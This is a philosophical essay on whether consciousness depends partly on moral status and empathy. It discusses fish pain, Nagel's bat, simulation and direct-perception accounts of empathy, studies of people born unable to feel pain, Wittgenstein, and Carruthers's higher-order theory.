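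If moral facts are grounds, a fish's moral status is one of the facts that make it conscious, together with facts about its brain and behaviour. If moral facts are anchors, the criteria for consciousness include only non-moral features, and moral facts explain why those features are the criteria. A biologist could then apply the criteria without thinking about ethics. Gough does not choose between these versions. He thinks the anchoring version is compatible with physicalism, because being conscious would consist in having a hugely complicated physical property, one that covers every physical arrangement able to give a system moral status.

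The anchoring version sounds more modest, but it implies that a dog's pain depends on how a category got its boundaries, which is hard to believe. A teapot does depend on this. If nobody had ever made tea, the same piece of pottery could have existed, unchanged, without being a teapot. Gough replies that he has no intuitions about anchoring either way, and that people often overlook the moral side of a category. For example, many think that a country is a democracy purely because of its procedures, when which countries deserve the name is plausibly also a moral question. But someone who knows how a country is run does not suppose that a further hidden fact makes it a democracy, while many people do suppose that there is such a fact about pain.

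### Conscious systems and conscious states

Scientists often study consciousness by comparing conscious and unconscious states in humans. They might find that the conscious states influence activity across the whole brain, and then look for states that do the same in other animals. Gough thinks this method can go wrong. The feature may distinguish a person's conscious states from their unconscious ones only because a person is already a conscious system. Another system could have states with the same feature but lack something that the system as a whole needs to be conscious.

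His example is a digital thermometer that keeps a record of its own readings. On one kind of theory, a state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state. The thermometer has states that represent temperature and others that represent those states, yet hardly anyone would call it conscious. The distinction also helps him explain why a person can tell that her toothache is conscious without thinking about morality. She already takes for granted that she is a conscious being who matters, so she only has to ask whether the toothache is conscious.

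This is compatible with a moral requirement on conscious systems but doesn't show that there is one. The requirement the thermometer fails to meet might instead be having a nervous system or being complex enough. For a positive argument, Gough turns to the scientific dispute over whether fish feel pain.

### The dispute over fish pain

According to Gough, researchers who accept that fish feel pain and researchers who deny it agree on five things:

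1. Injured fish enter a state that helps them to avoid damage, competes with their other motives, responds to painkillers and changes their behaviour in the long term.
2. If fish are conscious systems, this state is conscious.
3. If this state is conscious, fish are conscious systems.
4. If this state is conscious, it is pain.
5. If fish feel pain or are conscious, people should treat them differently.

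If they agree on all this, they cannot be disagreeing mainly about how fish behave. Gough thinks they disagree about how strict the criteria for pain should be, and so about how closely a fish must resemble a human. Fish are like humans in some ways and unlike them in many others, and nobody requires a complete match, so something has to determine which similarities count.

Sneddon and colleagues, who think that fish feel pain, say they chose criteria that reflect what pain is for, which is avoiding damage. Gough replies that the criteria do not fit this description. One criterion is whether a fish will give something up to get a painkiller, but dulling its pain this way does not protect the animal better from damage, and may leave it less protected. The criteria also omit abilities that help humans avoid damage, such as reflecting on which activities are likely to hurt.

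He thinks the painkiller test makes sense only if researchers want to know whether the state is bad to be in, apart from any injury. When they ask whether fish show fear, learn from injury and weigh one motive against another, they seem to want to know whether fish can recognize the state as bad. Both features would give the state moral importance. He concludes that researchers already pick out the morally important similarities and would make more progress if they did so openly.

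### Whether the parties disagree about evidence

A simpler explanation is that researchers choose these tests because they are good evidence of pain. Birch (2022) describes a study in which Robyn Crook injected some pygmy octopuses with acetic acid. They groomed the injured spot until a local anaesthetic stopped them. They also came to avoid the chamber where they had been injected and to prefer one where they were placed after the anaesthetic. A reflex could make an animal recoil from acid, but it would not explain why the animal later favours the place where it got relief.

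Human pain feels bad, so a test for pain should look for a state that is bad for the animal. Researchers could choose such a test without any moral premise, because being bad for the animal is not the same as being morally important, even if one always brings the other. Someone who wanted to make fish suffer would have reason to use the same tests as someone who wanted to spare them.

The explanation also has to cover the researchers who deny that fish feel pain. Gough reports that some of them argue that fish lack the necessary brain structures. Birch says there is clear evidence that conscious experience is closely tied to mechanisms in the neocortex, which evolved after mammals had split from other lineages. A researcher might reasonably take the absence of a neocortex as evidence against pain in fish. But a neocortex seems to matter morally only as a sign of feeling, so the moral option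 explains the criteria of those who deny fish pain much less well than the criteria of those who accept it.

Two problems could explain why the dispute has lasted so long among well-informed people, even if no moral fact plays any part in consciousness. The philosopher Matthias Michel, whose argument Birch cites, describes a circular one. To find out whether pain can occur in very different kinds of brain, researchers need to know whether animals with such brains feel it, but to find that out, they first need to know whether pain can occur in such brains. Birch thinks there may be a deeper problem if a popular form of materialism is true. In humans, the word "conscious" would refer to both a functional property, such as making information available throughout the brain, and the particular neurons that carry out this function in mammals. The two always occur together in people who can report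 their experiences. Fish may have one without the other, and the concept of consciousness would then not settle which one matters.

Birch's argument could still be used to support the moral option. He imagines birds that evolve human-level intelligence and form their own concept of consciousness by reflecting on their own brains. They could decide that mammals don't count as conscious because mammals lack the right kind of neurons. Humans who find this outrageous should hesitate to exclude birds on the same grounds. A defender of the anchoring version could say that this moral reason makes the functional property the right criterion. Birch doesn't say this himself. He remarks that a bleak result may be a reason to hope for a theory on which consciousness fits its ethical role more neatly, but that rejecting a view because it is bleak would be wishful thinking.

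Explicit moral debate probably wouldn't end the dispute about fish either. The fifth point of agreement is that people should treat fish differently *if* fish feel pain. Most of the researchers would presumably say that whether fish matter morally depends on whether they feel anything, which is the question in dispute. Moral considerations can still help to decide how much evidence to demand before protecting fish. Birch supports erring on the side of caution when a common practice may cause severe suffering. But that is a reason to act as though fish were conscious, and it has no bearing on whether they are.

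### Zombies and the hard problem

A *philosophical zombie* is an imaginary being that is physically and functionally just like a human but has no experience. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers considers a runaway trolley that will kill either one conscious human or five zombies, and judges fairly strongly that one should save the human. He is much less sure about a choice between one conscious chicken and a planet of zombies, and says that in practice he would kill the chicken, partly because he might be wrong about zombies. Many people share his judgement in the first case, and they seem to reach it by reasoning that zombies matter less *because* they are not conscious, an explanation that is hard to give under the moral option.

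Gough answers that the thought experiment requires readers not to imagine the zombie's inner life. On his view, saying that the zombie is not conscious means only that it is not a fit object of empathy, so it seems to lose moral status because readers refuse to empathize with it. People can conceive of such a being, but he denies that one is possible, because there could be no good reason to empathize with a human and not with a perfect copy. His position is consistent, but readers of the story do have a reason to withhold empathy, since the zombie has no experiences to imagine. Gough has to treat that reason as merely repeating the conclusion.

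He also offers a new account of the hard problem. Philosophers have long found it hard to derive conclusions about what ought to be from premises about what is. If consciousness is partly a moral matter, deriving it from facts about the brain is hard for the same reason. This account works best for pain. It works less well for an experience of blue, which places no one under a moral obligation, even though it is just as hard to see why activity in the visual system should come with that experience.

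### A perceiver with no interests

If something could be conscious without having moral status, the moral option would be false. In *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, Shepherd describes a possible case, a clump of laboratory-grown brain tissue with light-sensitive cups. It has a stream of vivid visual experiences but no feelings, goals or interests, and Shepherd judges that it would have no moral status. Chalmers is less certain about a similar case, a blob on the ocean floor that has an occasional experience of brightness, and leans toward granting it some status.

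Gough grants that such a *passive perceiver* makes no demands on anyone. A person who empathized with it properly would learn that it needed nothing from her. But Gough holds that it still has moral status. If it became distressed, that would matter directly, whereas a similar state in an unconscious system would not.

In *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, Lee (2025) argues that a being whose only possible experience is of a neutral grey has a welfare of zero, whereas a thing without experience has no level of welfare. Lee compares this to the difference between a photon, which has an electric charge of zero, and the number three, which has no charge at all. The passive perceiver could have moral status in a similar sense, even though nothing about it currently calls for action.

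But this reply creates a problem for Gough, who has to explain why distress would matter in the passive perceiver and not in the unconscious system. He says the system's distress would not be conscious, so consciousness seems to explain the moral difference, as his opponents claim.

### Rainforests

Gough thinks that a rainforest may have interests, which may give it some moral status, but he does not think it is conscious. (Lee doubts that even a houseplant has welfare in the full sense, because it is odd to ask whether its life is worth living.) Gough's view is consistent with the moral option, which requires more than moral status for consciousness. He says that a rainforest lacks anything like beliefs or a point of view, and has no states of the kind that are conscious in conscious systems. It is therefore not a fit object of empathy.

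These further conditions are sensible, but they may make moral status redundant. A cat has a point of view and the right kind of states, and a rainforest has neither, which seems enough to explain why only the cat is conscious. Moral status would make a difference of its own only if there could be a system that met every other condition but was unconscious because it did not matter morally, and Gough describes no such system. The anchoring version avoids this problem because it uses moral facts only to explain why a point of view and the right states are the criteria for consciousness. However, it then depends even more on the argument about fish.

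### Whether the explanation runs backwards

Gough's paper seems to have drawn no published reply, but other recent work defends the opposite order of explanation. Lee, who does not discuss the moral option, argues that being conscious is what makes something capable of faring well or badly, and assumes that anything with this capacity has moral status. This would explain why arguments about embryos and brain-damaged patients so often depend on whether they are conscious. Chalmers suggests that things can be meaningful, and so valuable, only to a conscious being. The case is simplest for pain. As Shepherd notes, the disvalue of an experience that feels bad is apparent in what it is like to have it, and no prior moral fact seems necessary.

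Gough replies that both orders of explanation can be right. A fish's moral status might help to explain why it is conscious, while the pain it feels on a hook explains why people should release it. He adds that two facts might even help to explain each other, and that ruling this out would be contentious. If moral facts are only anchors, they do not compete with explanations of why this particular fish matters.

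The reply shows that the moral option is compatible with much of what its rivals say, but the argument from fish still has to show that the option is true. Chalmers starts with moral status because his intuitions about it are often clearer than his intuitions about welfare, but he thinks welfare may explain moral status. Researchers might likewise use moral importance as a guide to consciousness because consciousness produces moral importance, just as doctors look for a fever when they suspect an infection because infections cause fevers.

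### Whether "appropriate" already assumes consciousness

Imaginative empathy is appropriate toward a dog but not toward a doll, most obviously because the dog has experiences to imagine. If "appropriate" just means that the target has such experiences, the moral option amounts only to the claim that conscious beings are those that have experiences, which explains nothing.

To avoid this, Gough needs an account of appropriateness that does not mention consciousness. He says a being is an appropriate object of empathy partly because of its moral status, so the account could start there if moral status had some basis other than consciousness. Some philosophers think it does. Levy (2024), in *Consciousness Ain't All That*, urges readers to take seriously the view that functional properties ground moral considerability. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, argues that autonomy can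 give a being moral standing even if nothing can be good or bad for it.

Neither proposal fits the moral option very well. Few people would call a fish autonomous, so autonomy could not make empathy with fish appropriate. Functional properties could, but if they give the fish moral status and that status helps to make it conscious, it would be simpler to say that the functional properties make it conscious directly. Gough also has in mind a narrower moral status than the kind he grants to rainforests, and he relies on the idea of a conscious state when he explains the difference in the case of the passive perceiver.

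He could accept that the account is circular but deny that the circularity is vicious. A joke is funny if it merits amusement, and nobody can explain amusement without mentioning what is funny, yet the connection still tells us something about humour. On this reading, the moral option would describe how consciousness and empathy are related without reducing either to anything else. It would no longer help much with the distribution problem, because someone who did not know whether a fish was conscious would be equally unsure whether it merited empathy.

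### Empathy as a research method

Gough thinks scientists could make progress on that problem by using empathy in a disciplined way. A researcher would learn how an animal's nervous system works, watch the animal carefully in its own surroundings, and then use what she had learned to imagine its position. He points out that anthropologists, psychiatrists and some students of animal behaviour already work like this, and that researchers on health and well-being need moral judgement to decide what they are studying, which doesn't make their work less scientific. He hopes that such judgements about an animal's inner life could be rigorous and even falsifiable.

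The method's track record comes mostly from cases in which nobody doubts that the subject is conscious. A psychiatrist can ask a patient whether she has imagined his despair correctly, but a biologist can't ask a fish. A biologist who imagined being an injured fish might predict that it would leave its shelter to reach water containing a painkiller, and an experiment could test that prediction. But even if the fish did leave, a sceptic could accept that it was in a state that drove it toward relief and still deny that it felt anything. By Gough's own account, researchers who deny that fish feel pain already take this position.

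## The view that empathy gives knowledge of other minds

Gough's advice that biologists should imagine being the animal assumes that imagining can teach them something about it. Several philosophers have defended that assumption for human beings, holding that empathy is one way people learn what others feel, and some think it is the main way. If they are right, the friend who flinched at the yelp may have had a reason to believe the dog was in pain, whether or not the flinch caused her belief.

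These philosophers disagree about what empathy is. Alvin Goldman and Karsten Stueber think it recreates the other's state in oneself. Max Scheler and Edith Stein, who wrote in Germany early in the twentieth century, took it to be a kind of perception. Followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein start from responses that come before any belief about minds. Even if one of these accounts is correct, empathy may not show whether a fish is conscious. "The dog is in pain" attributes a particular experience, and most people who say it already assume that dogs have experiences. Empathy could help people tell pain from fear in creatures that feel something without helping them find out which creatures do.

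### Using one's own mind as a model

Many philosophers and psychologists believe that people understand one another by applying an informal theory of the mind, which includes generalizations like "thirsty people look for water." Simulation theorists, who began to challenge this view in the 1980s, think that people can manage with much less knowledge, because a person's own mind works much like other people's and she can use it as a model. An engineer does something similar when he tests a small wing in a wind tunnel instead of calculating the airflow.

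Suppose a woman hears that her brother has missed the last train home. She could simulate his reaction like this:

1. She works out what he believes and wants, and sets aside anything she knows that he does not.
2. She takes on those beliefs and desires in pretence.
3. She lets her own decision-making or emotional system run on them "off-line", so that she does not actually put on her coat.
4. She registers the result, perhaps a sinking feeling and an urge to ring for a taxi.
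5. She attributes that result to him.

According to the encyclopedia article *Simulation Theory*, a person can judge how someone feels after missing a train without believing any general principle about how missed trains affect people. She relies instead on how her own mind responds when she imagines missing the train.

Some simulation may be quicker and less deliberate. Theodor Lipps, the German philosopher whose *Einfühlung* Titchener translated as "empathy", suggested in 1907 that people who see an angry face tend to imitate it inwardly without noticing, so they seem simply to see the anger. The discovery of mirror neurons revived his idea, because some of the same brain areas respond when a person has an emotion and when she sees it in someone else's face. Goldman, in *Mirroring, Mindreading, and Simulation*, argues that some simple attributions are based on mirroring, but that mirroring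 alone does not amount to attributing a state to anyone. Other attributions rely on imagination. Stueber likewise separates "basic" from "reenactive" empathy. The friend's flinch might be mirroring, while she uses imagination to picture a boot on her own foot, and one could be a better guide to the dog than the other.

The woman can go wrong at any step. She may start with a false idea of her brother's situation, or of what it means to him. Peter Winch's example was the medieval knight, whose thinking a modern reader can hardly recreate without first learning a good deal about his society. Her own knowledge may also influence the pretence. If she knows that their father is already driving to the station, she may feel calm and underestimate her brother's dismay. Even with the right inputs, her mind may respond differently from his, as it will if she enjoys walking at night and he is afraid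 of the dark.

She may also misidentify the result, taking her own worry for his anger. Goldman thinks a simulator must recognize her own state by introspection before she can attribute it to someone else. Robert Gordon, another simulation theorist, disagrees. *Simulation Theory With or Without Introspection* defends him with an idea from Wittgenstein, that a person who says "I'm in pain" expresses her pain without first looking inward to identify it. On this approach, the woman could imagine herself into her brother's position and say "this is hopeless" from there, without inspecting her own feelings. That would remove one opportunity for error but leave the others.

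Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, thought that because of these dangers, empathy could suggest a hypothesis about why someone acted but could not justify it. Only evidence of general regularities could do that. Stueber replies that regularities are not enough when the question is what someone's reasons were. Any of a person's many other beliefs might bear on what she has reason to do, and nobody has managed to write rules for picking out the relevant ones. People pick them out by rethinking the other person's thoughts. This is a good reply about the brother, who may be weighing the cost of a taxi against an early meeting. It helps much less with the dog's sore paw, because the dog's pain is not the result of reasoning.

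### What simulation takes for granted

Dennett raised a different objection, that simulation is really a form of theorizing. If he pretended to be a suspension bridge and wondered what he would do when the wind blew, he argued, what came to mind would depend on how much physics he knew. Goldman answered in 1989 that simulating a person is different, because the simulator's mind goes through the same kind of process as the other person's. If the inputs match and the two processes work alike, the outputs will match too, even if the simulator has no theory of either process.

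The answer works for people, but a simulator must assume a lot before she begins. Someone who imagines being the bridge in a gale may well feel a sort of strain, but she does not attribute it to the bridge because she already believes that bridges feel nothing. She could not have learned this from the exercise itself. She could carry out all five steps for a doll, and the resulting feeling would be just as vivid as the one she has on behalf of her brother. Simulation can therefore support a judgement about *which* experience someone is having, given that they have a mind relevantly like one's own, but not the judgement that they have such a mind.

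Lipps saw a related problem in Mill's argument from analogy. He argued that to infer another person's anger from our own, we would have to think of a feeling that belonged to another "I", and our own anger gives us no idea of such a feeling. Lipps thought empathy supplied this idea. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he did not explain why feeling one's way into another person is more than projecting one's own state onto them.

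Stueber's basic empathy may do better. He argues that people's brains respond differently to other people and to objects from the start, so people do not first perceive a body and then wonder whether it has a mind. If so, the problem of other minds starts from a false picture of perception. But the argument depends on what the mirroring mechanisms are for, and several researchers think they become active only after the brain has worked out by other means what the other person is doing. Jean Decety, a neuroscientist, adds that the brain areas that respond to another's pain respond to it as a sign of danger and do not track what the pain is like. Such a mechanism could make the friend flinch at the yelp whether or not the dog felt anything.

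### Nagel's bat

The best-known argument about the limits of imagining another's experience concerns bats, which most people assume are conscious. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, first published in 1974, Nagel (2024) chose bats because they are mammals, so their consciousness is no more in doubt than that of mice or whales, yet they perceive the world in a way that humans do not. Most bats navigate by sonar. They emit rapid, high-pitched shrieks and use the echoes to judge the distance, size, shape, motion and texture of objects about as precisely as humans can by sight.

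Nagel tries to imagine being a bat. He pictures having webbed arms and poor eyesight, chasing insects at dusk, and spending his days hanging upside down in an attic. This tells him what it would be like for *him* to behave as a bat does, but he wants to know what it is like for the bat. Adding to his present experience or taking parts of it away does not help, because everything he imagines comes from his own experience. He can form a "schematic" idea of the bat's experience. For instance, he believes that bats feel some version of pain, fear, hunger and lust, but he cannot imagine how these feel to a bat.

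Nagel thinks that a being can have experiences that humans cannot imagine. Intelligent Martians might be equally unable to imagine human experience, he says, and if they decided that humans had no definite experience, humans would know that they were wrong. Similarly, Nagel cannot imagine the experience of someone deaf and blind from birth, but he still believes that the person has it. So if a biologist tries to imagine being an octopus and can't, her failure is evidence about her imagination and not about the octopus.

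The biologist would learn just as little if she succeeded in imagining life as an octopus. In a note, Nagel describes "sympathetic" imagination, in which a person imagines a mental state by putting herself into a state that resembles it. If the biologist imagines having eight arms and feels bewildered, the bewilderment is her own. The octopus may find eight arms normal, or may feel nothing. Nagel uses the same idea to explain why people can so easily imagine a living brain without any experience. They can picture how the brain would look without also imagining a feeling to go with it. Because these two acts of imagination are independent, the brain and the experience will seem separable even if one necessarily comes with the other. For the same reason, being able to picture an injured fish that feels no pain is not evidence against fish pain.

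Some philosophers think Nagel underestimates how far imagination can reach. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Unlimited imagination* grants that humans cannot have a bat's experiences, but asks why it should follow that they cannot imagine them. Nagel himself allows that the imagination is "remarkably flexible". He mentions blind people who detect objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and suggests that anyone who knew what that was like might extend it to form a rough idea of bat sonar. Writers on empathy describe how people similarly build up an idea of combat or parenthood from testimony, novels and smaller experiences of their own. All this could improve a person's judgement about what a bat's experience is like, but not about whether bats have experience at all. Nagel is confident that they do, but he never argues for this from having imagined their experience. He avoids wasps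 and flounders because people "gradually shed their faith" that animals have experience as they consider ones less like themselves.

### Seeing the feeling in the face

Simulation theory and the argument from analogy both assume that other people's feelings are hidden and that an observer must work them out from something else. *Direct Social Perception* (Krueger, 2018) quotes one psychologist who calls mental states "completely hidden from the senses" and another who calls them "unobservable constructs". Scheler rejected this assumption and held that people recognize feelings directly in faces, gestures and tones of voice. For example, when a man opens a letter and his face falls, his wife seems to see that he is sad without first noticing the corners of his mouth turning down and inferring his sadness from them. Dan Zahavi and other recent philosophers have taken up Scheler's view.

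Stein also denied that empathy is inference, and thought it was a unique kind of experience. In empathy, the wife is aware of a feeling as her husband's, which distinguishes empathy from emotional contagion. Svenaeus (2017) explains that for Stein empathy develops in three steps. First, the wife sees the sadness in her husband's face. Then she is drawn into it and attends, with him, to what he is sad about. Finally, she faces the sadness as his again, and now understands it better. The second step looks much like simulation, and *Direct perception and simulation* argues that Stein's account could reconcile the two theories. On a combined view, the wife would perceive that her husband is unhappy and use imagination to understand why and how.

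If people do perceive feelings, they need no argument to justify ordinary beliefs about them. Someone who sees a lamp shining may believe that it is on unless she has a reason for doubt, and the wife would be in the same position. The obvious objection is that an actor can produce the same fallen face without being sad, so it seems that people see only the face. Defenders can answer that all perception is fallible. A straight stick looks bent in water, but nobody concludes that people never see the shapes of sticks.

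A harder problem is that how quickly and easily the feeling appears does not show what produced it. A chess master sees at a glance that a bishop is in danger because she has spent years learning the game. The wife's recognition might likewise depend on rapid processes she is unaware of, such as mirroring or unconscious inference. Scheler could be right about what recognizing sadness is like for her, but his description would not explain how she does it or how reliably she would do it with an unfamiliar creature.

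Direct perception does seem to bear on whether the other is conscious at all, since to see sadness in a face is to see someone who is sad. But it depends on expressions that people know how to read. A dolphin's jaw curves upward in what looks like a smile, even when the animal is frightened or dead. A fish has no expression that most people could interpret. Judging by perception alone, people would conclude that the dolphin is always happy and that the fish probably feels nothing. A defender will say that experience corrects such mistakes, as it does with the stick. But people can take the stick out of the water and feel that it is straight, and they have no equally simple way to check whether a fish feels anything.

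In *The essence of acts of empathy*, the opening chapter of a work from 1917, Stein (1989) observes that every dispute about empathy rests on the assumption "that foreign subjects and their experience are given to us". She wanted to describe what it is for them to be given to us. Her method, the "phenomenological reduction", sets aside the question of whether things really are as they appear, so her description could not prove that other subjects exist, and she did not intend it to.

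Thompson (2001), in *Empathy and Consciousness*, argues that empathy is a precondition of any science of consciousness, because the mind that scientists study is an abstraction from people's empathic understanding of one another. The science probably couldn't have started any other way, since researchers had to recognize other people as having experiences before they could compare reports with brain scans. But a science can correct the perceptions it started from, as astronomy corrected much of what people thought they saw in the sky. So even if Thompson is right about how the study of consciousness began, researchers may have to reject their empathic judgments about whether fish are conscious.

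### People who have never felt pain

Simulation and direct perception theories make different predictions about someone who has never been in pain. If a simple simulation theory is right, she should be bad at recognizing pain in others, because she cannot recreate a state she has never been in. If people directly see pain in its expression, she might recognize it in a face and have trouble only when there is no expression to see.

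A few such people exist. In congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare inherited condition, the nerve fibres that carry pain signals do not work properly. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, compared people with this condition and healthy volunteers. According to The Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006), none of the twelve patients showed discomfort or drew back when examiners pricked them, pinched them, pressed hard on them, or touched them with something at 0 or 50 degrees Celsius.

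The participants judged other people's pain in three ways. They read short descriptions of events, such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller or being bitten by a mosquito, and rated from 1 to 10 how much each would hurt another person. They judged pain from facial expressions. They also watched clips of accidents, including a skateboarder falling on his back and a gymnast dropping from a bar, and rated the victims' pain. The clips did not include the victims' faces or cries.

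The patients' ratings of the written descriptions did not differ from the volunteers', and the two groups were very similar in how readily they saw pain in faces. But the patients gave significantly lower ratings to the accident clips, their ratings varied more from one patient to another, and they reacted with less aversion. Among the patients, but not the volunteers, those who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy attributed more pain to both the faces and the accident victims.

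So a person can recognize pain without ever having felt it. The results partly fit direct perception, since the patients did best when they could see an expression. But they had spent their lives among people who wince, cry out and explain what hurts, and could have learned what a grimace means without perceiving pain in it. They knew how bad a dentist's drill is supposed to be, presumably because people had told them, but probably nobody had told them how much it hurts to fall off a particular gymnastics bar. A volunteer who remembers a few falls can form a rough idea by imagining herself in the gymnast's place, as simulation theory would predict. The experiment cannot decide between these explanations, because it had only twelve patients and its tests differed in more than whether an expression was visible.

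The link with empathy scores could mean that patients who respond strongly to others use their feelings to make up for what they lack. It could also mean that people who care more about others watch them more closely and learn more about what hurts. The questionnaire measured a general tendency, so it cannot show what a patient was feeling as she watched the gymnast fall.

Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron then scanned the brains of people with the condition. According to the passage quoted in ShockMD's *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research* (2009), they expected the patients to show less activity than other people in the anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, areas that researchers had linked to automatic resonance with others' pain. They also predicted that the patients would make more use of midline areas involved in taking another's emotional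 perspective. Jarrett (2009), in *The empathic powers of those who can’t feel pain*, reports that thirteen patients and thirteen healthy volunteers watched injuries to body parts and faces in pain. One image showed a finger caught in a pair of shears (Science News, *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine*).

The insula and mid-cingulate cortex also responded in the patients, who had never felt physical pain. This was surprising if activity there is a sign that observers are running their own pain circuits. Danziger's team suggested that these areas respond to how emotionally unpleasant a scene is. They are also active in grief and social exclusion, which the patients could have experienced and may have drawn on to understand the injuries. The results better matched the expectation about midline areas, where higher empathy scores went with more activity only among the patients.

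The groups also differed in autonomic arousal, which rose with activity in the insula and mid-cingulate cortex in the volunteers but not in the patients. If these patients read faces as well as the twelve in the earlier experiment, people can recognize pain without the usual connection between that brain activity and arousal. This counts against the view that the connection is necessary for knowing that someone is hurt. Arousal may still help people who have it, and the patients' low ratings of the accidents are consistent with the idea that bodily resonance helps when other signs are missing.

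Other studies suggest that most people do draw on their own capacity for pain. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* describes an experiment in which hypnosis temporarily lowered the pain sensitivity of people who could normally feel pain. Their brains then responded less to pictures of others in pain. The paper also offers more ordinary explanations for the scans of patients born without pain. The insula and cingulate cortex may respond to anything striking, or these patients' brains may have developed differently. *Pain suffering and the self* discusses people born without a particular limb. When they see an injury to that limb in someone else, brain areas linked to emotional empathy still activate, and the paper attributes their understanding of the pain to inference.

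In *The Stuff of Superheroes*, however, a man with the condition named Paul says that he has trouble showing empathy to people in pain because he finds pain hard to understand. As a child, he broke his own fingers when his parents refused him snacks before dinner. He may still be able to tell when someone is hurt, and his difficulty does not lead him to doubt that other people suffer. It seems closer to Nagel's difficulty in knowing what it is like to be a bat.

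The patients complicate Robbins and Jack's claim that nobody can fully regard another person as sad without understanding sadness, because someone who has never felt physical pain can apparently recognize it in others and even be upset by it. But the patients had presumably felt fear, loneliness and disappointment, and so knew what a bad experience is like. The experiments do not show how someone who had never felt anything unpleasant would judge a face showing pain. They also involved only human victims, whom every participant already took to be conscious, so they tested how well people judge what another person feels and how strongly.

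### An attitude towards a soul

Wittgenstein thought philosophers were wrong to suppose that people *believe* others are conscious, as one might believe there is life on another planet. "My attitude towards him is an attitude towards a soul", he wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), adding that he was not of the opinion that the man had one. By "soul" he meant what people respond to when they comfort someone, feel embarrassed in front of him or ask where it hurts, not an immaterial substance hidden in the body.

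Wittgenstein argued that if a child learned what "pain" meant only by attending to her own pains, she could not understand the idea of a pain she did not feel, or even wonder whether her brother was hurt. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this goes further than Lipps's criticism of Mill, because it traces the problem to the assumption that people get their mental concepts from their own case alone. It also threatens any account of empathy that relies on the same assumption. Wittgenstein proposed instead that the response comes first. People tend the injuries of others as naturally as they tend their own, and they learn to talk about pain on the basis of such reactions. When a toddler falls over, her father picks her up before he has formed any view about her mind. Later she learns to say "it hurts", partly as a replacement for crying.

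Winch developed the idea in a 1980 lecture, *Eine Einstellung zur Seele* ("An Attitude Towards a Soul"). He argued that the attitude does not rest on a prior theory that others are conscious, and he borrowed an illustration from the French philosopher Simone Weil. People move about a room differently when a visitor is there than when they are alone, and they step aside for someone in the street differently from how they step around a billboard. They make these adjustments without forming an opinion about whether the other person has experiences.

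Raimond Gaita extended the argument to animals in *The Philosopher's Dog* (2002), much of which is about animals he lived with. He denies that people learned that dogs have feelings by collecting evidence. In his view, people formed their concepts of feeling and intention in their dealings with animals as well as with one another. They learned to use the word "pain" partly by living with dogs, so a philosopher who demands proof that a yelping dog feels anything has forgotten what the word means.

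This account is less demanding than Robbins and Jack's, because the calm vet shows an attitude towards a soul just by handling the dog gently. It also explains better than simulation does why nobody starts by wondering whether her brother has a mind. Infants respond to other people very early. Thompson cites experiments in which newborns, some less than an hour old, copied an adult's facial gestures. Later researchers have had difficulty reproducing the effect, however, and a baby could copy a face without treating it as a person's.

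Of the three accounts, Wittgenstein's bears most directly on whether a being has experiences at all, but it does not offer the attitude as evidence. Winch and Gaita would say that the friend needs no justification for treating the dog as a creature that can suffer, because doubt has no place there. Even if they are right that people's certainty about dogs does not come from evidence, a sceptic could still ask whether those people are correct. Gaita answers that the sceptic's question depends on a concept of pain that makes sense only because people already respond to creatures like dogs. This argument makes it hard to doubt that dogs feel pain while still talking about pain in the ordinary way, but it may not rule out a mistake. People once confidently classed whales as fish, and they discovered the error while continuing to talk about fish.

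The account is also least definite where people most need guidance. Wittgenstein remarked that it is hard to imagine a stone having sensations, but that on looking at a wriggling fly one finds that pain "seems able to get a foothold". Much depends on how a body moves, and an oyster gives an onlooker little to respond to. People react differently to fish. One angler throws back a thrashing trout because he cannot bear to watch it, while another, who has landed thousands, carries on fishing. Both learned the word "pain" in the same way and would apply it to the same dog. If they disagree about the trout, neither can settle the question by citing his own response, and they will have to look at what else is known about fish.

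## Views that keep emotion out of the judgement

Several philosophers and scientists think that an angler who feels uncomfortable watching a trout thrash should give that discomfort no weight in judging whether the fish is suffering. They can think this and still care about fish. Peter Carruthers, a philosopher of mind, thought that people's intuitions about animal consciousness come from their own imaginations and are worth very little as evidence. On another account, the angler feels uncomfortable because he has already judged that the trout is in pain, so the feeling comes too late to affect that judgement. Researchers who use lists of indicators of consciousness would ask him to set the feeling aside and find out how the fish is organized.

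### Sympathy without imagination

In work published between 1999 and 2004, which Gough discusses, Carruthers defended a *higher-order thought theory*, according to which a mental state is conscious only if the creature also represents itself as being in that state. A dog with a sore paw has a first-order state that represents the damage and makes it limp. To feel the soreness consciously, it would also need a second-order state that represents the first. Carruthers thought it implausible that many animals have second-order states of the right kind, so he was prepared to deny that they are phenomenally conscious.

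He knew that most people would find this absurd, but replied that their intuition is no more than a "by-product of imaginative identification" with animals. His reasoning seems to be that an owner who watches her dog limp imagines having a sore paw, and can only do this by imagining how it would feel. The pain she imagines is therefore conscious, whether or not the dog's own state is. She would have the same intuition in either case, so it is no evidence about whether the dog is in conscious pain.

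This is a good argument against relying on that intuition, but it gives no reason to think that the dog feels nothing. The case against animal consciousness still depends entirely on the higher-order theory. The argument also seems to apply to other people, because the owner imagines their pains in the same way. Carruthers could answer that people talk about their experiences, which is evidence of second-order states that does not depend on anyone's imagination.

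Carruthers argued that we would still have reason to treat animals well if they were not conscious. In his view, the states that matter morally are first-order ones, such as frustrated desires and suffering, which an animal can have without phenomenal consciousness. He proposed that "sympathy and imagination can, and should, be pulled apart". A person can learn from the outside what state an animal is in and want to help it, without imagining being the animal. The calm vet seems to do this. On Carruthers's view, she may understand the dog better than its owner does, because she responds to its frustrated desire to walk without attributing to it an experience it may not have.

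Gough accepts that people can want to help, and can recognize a duty to help, without imagining anything, but he doubts that they can have full-blooded sympathy that way. He also points out that Carruthers himself assumes that people normally come to regard other beings as conscious by identifying with them in imagination, and that the ordinary view ties consciousness closely to moral status. Gough takes both points to make his own view look like the natural starting position. But a way of forming beliefs can be normal without being reliable. Carruthers is describing what causes people to attribute consciousness, and he thinks this cause discredits the attribution.

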